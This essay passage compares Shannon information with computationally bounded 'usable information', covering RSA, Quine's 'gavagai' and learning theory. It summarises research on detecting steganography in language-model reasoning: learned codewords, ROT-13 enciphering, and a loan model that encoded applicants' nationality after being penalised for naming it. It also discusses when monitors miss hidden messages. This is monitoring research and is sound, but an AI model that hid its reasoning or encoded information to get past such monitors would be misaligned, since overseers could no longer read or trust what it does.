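H_V depends on the best method in V, even if the observer can't find that method. For any fixed N, there is a short, fast program with the factors already written into it, so if V contains all fast programs, the usable information is one bit. To get a value near zero, we can assume that the sender picks a new N each time and treat N as part of the evidence, since no short program can contain the factors of every possible N. Alternatively, we can limit V to methods the observer could find. Xu and colleagues do something similar in their RSA example, where V is a set of methods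 for processing ordinary language.

### How computation can add usable information

In Shannon's theory, processing a message can't increase the information it carries about anything else. This rule, the *data processing inequality*, does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message makes it easier to predict whatever the message is about. In the example with N = 55, replacing the ciphertext with its remainder after division by 5 adds no Shannon information, but an observer who can only look up a remainder in a short list can then read the bit.

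Processing helps only observers who could not have done it themselves. Decrypting a message first makes no difference to observers who can already combine every method in V with the decryption step.

This partly answers Hintikka's problem. Someone who spends a month factoring N receives no new evidence about the encrypted bits. After the month they can predict bits that they could not predict before, because the set of methods available to them has grown.

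Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. With a one-way function f, it is easy to predict f(x) from x but hard to predict x from f(x), whereas Shannon's measure is the same in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the distinction to the internal values of neural networks. These values may contain a lot of information about an answer in a form too complicated for a simple program to use.

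### Comparing two readers

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to look for hidden messages in language models' reasoning. It compares how much a text helps two readers. The *Receiver* can decode any hidden message, while the *Sentinel* has similar abilities but does not know the code. Older tests instead compare a suspicious text with innocent ones. They fail if the hidden message leaves the text's distribution unchanged, and they need a sample of reasoning known to be innocent, which nobody has.

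The Receiver and the Sentinel answer the same questions with and without the text. The information each can use is its improvement in accuracy, or in another measure of success, when it has the text. The *steganographic gap* is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's. Dividing this by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap, which is 1 if the text helps only the Receiver and 0 if it helps both equally.

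In one experiment, the models had to track whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another learned a larger code, in which "East" could also mean heads and "West" could also mean tails.

| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 0.92 |
| Four words | Two words | 0.29 |
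| Two words | None | 0.70 |

The Sentinel lacked two codewords in both of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different. A reader who knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps work out the other words from how the text uses them. Anwar and colleagues conclude that one has to measure a Sentinel's ability, not just count the codewords it lacks.

When a Sentinel had more time to reason about the text, it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank. The text was the same, so this is an example of computation adding usable information.

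The gap also depends on the question. Anwar and colleagues enciphered reasoning about mathematics and other subjects with ROT-13, which changes letters but leaves numerals alone. The Sentinel could still answer the original questions from the enciphered text, so the gap was close to zero. But when they asked whether the text contained an inserted remark about being tested, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more of the words.

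A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid a message, because the Sentinel may simply be less capable than the Receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels of different abilities. A small gap can be misleading if the auditor asks the wrong question, if the Receiver deliberately does badly, or if the message affects its behaviour only later. Since both readers have limited computing power, the gap can't show whether an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the meaning from the text.

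### Evidence and the assumed family

So far we have accepted that the evidence entails the answer. This is true for an RSA modulus, but in most other cases the evidence entails the answer only together with an assumption about the kind of mechanism that produced it. For example, thirty letters of ciphertext may determine a key if the cipher is a simple substitution and the message is in English.

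Shannon reduced this dependence by treating the type of cipher as part of the key, and he argued that only extreme errors in the prior probabilities cause serious trouble. If the enemy gives the right type of cipher a probability of one in a million, the uncertainty rises by about 20 bits, and at 3.2 bits per letter, about six more letters of English make up for it. No amount of text will help an enemy who gives the right type a probability of zero.

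If the sender is unfamiliar enough, the prior probabilities may be meaningless. Shannon's example was a message intercepted between Martian invaders. We would not know what Martian messages are usually about or what kinds of cipher Martians use, so we would have no basis for calling one decryption more plausible than another. A code that a language model developed in training would raise the same problem, although a model trained on human text is likely to be more familiar to us than a Martian.

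Learning theory makes the same kind of assumption. The earlier calculation for rules that fit in a million bits is one case of a theorem by Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson describes. If the rule is one of H candidates and the learner sees

m = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

randomly chosen examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all is right about at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases. With 2^100 candidates, an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, about 8,300 examples are enough. But if the rule could be any function at all from 20-bit strings to 0 or 1, the formula asks for 73 million examples, although only about a million such strings exist. Without a smaller set of candidates, the examples tell the learner nothing about strings they haven't seen.

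### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that translation may have no right answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees whenever there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl.

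A second translator proposes that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker's answers fit this translation just as well. The translators could point first to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words they take to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a "yes" would fit both translations.

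An observer with unlimited computing power could list every translation that fits everything the speaker would ever say, but would still have no basis for choosing one. With a one-time pad, there is at least a correct answer, because the sender chose one particular list of shifts, even if the ciphertext doesn't reveal which. Quine claims that there is no fact about which translation is correct, because more than one fits the speaker's behaviour and, in his later argument, all the physical facts.

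Noam Chomsky objected that evidence also leaves scientific theories open, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that once we settle on a theory of nature, we take it to fix the facts about the world, but translation remains open even then. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed versions of the test with the ear and the foot, while Christopher Hookway argued that one can always adjust the rival translation to fit, however odd it becomes. Other critics think the conclusion is absurd because it would apply to our own words, and we seem to know what we mean by them.

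The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can have good practical reasons for choosing one translation over another, and Quine did not claim that translation is impossible in practice. If an observer only wants to predict when the speaker will say "gavagai", both translations work and can count as equivalent descriptions, like two keys that encrypt identically. If the observer wants to know what the speaker is referring to, the translations are different answers, and if Quine is right, the question has no determinate answer. Someone translating a language model's private notes into English has to choose between the same two goals.

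### What a failed search shows

When a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, the evidence may not determine the answer, or the answer may be too hard to find. An exhaustive search of a given family of candidates could distinguish these cases, because it would find that no candidate fits in the first, several fit in the second, and exactly one fits in the third. A search that covers only a tiny part of the family can find nothing in all three cases.

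How much a failed search should change our minds depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a text contains a hidden message. If our search finds 90% of such messages and fails this time, the probability of a message drops to 9%. If it finds only 1% of them, the probability drops to 49.7%. As with scans for unfamiliar backdoors, nobody knows the success rate for an unfamiliar kind of code, so we can't do this calculation.

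In an example from Anwar and colleagues, two readers failed to find something that was probably there. The researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality, and it learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh.

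They then asked the trained model and an ordinary version of it to work out applicants' nationalities from the summaries. The trained model was right 44% of the time and the ordinary one 46%, and the summaries had not helped either. Yet both could predict the loan decision from the same summaries with 88% accuracy. If all the applicants were English or Welsh, anyone who knew the biased rule could have turned those predictions into equally accurate predictions of nationality. The summaries contained the information in an easily readable form, but neither model connected the loan decision to nationality.

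Sometimes we can rule out one of the explanations without a better search. A unicity calculation can show that a text is long enough to determine its key, if it has one. Tests on known examples can show how often a search succeeds. Such tests led researchers to suspect that Z340 was not a plain homophonic substitution.

Gödel wrote in his letter that if a machine could find proofs of n symbols in a number of steps proportional to n or n², mathematicians could choose a very large n, and if the machine found nothing, they would have no reason to think about the problem any further. A similarly fast method for finding keys would let us conclude from a failed search that no key in the family fits, but we could still have searched the wrong family. For example, a machine could have correctly ruled out every plain homophonic substitution for Z340 even though the cipher contained a message.
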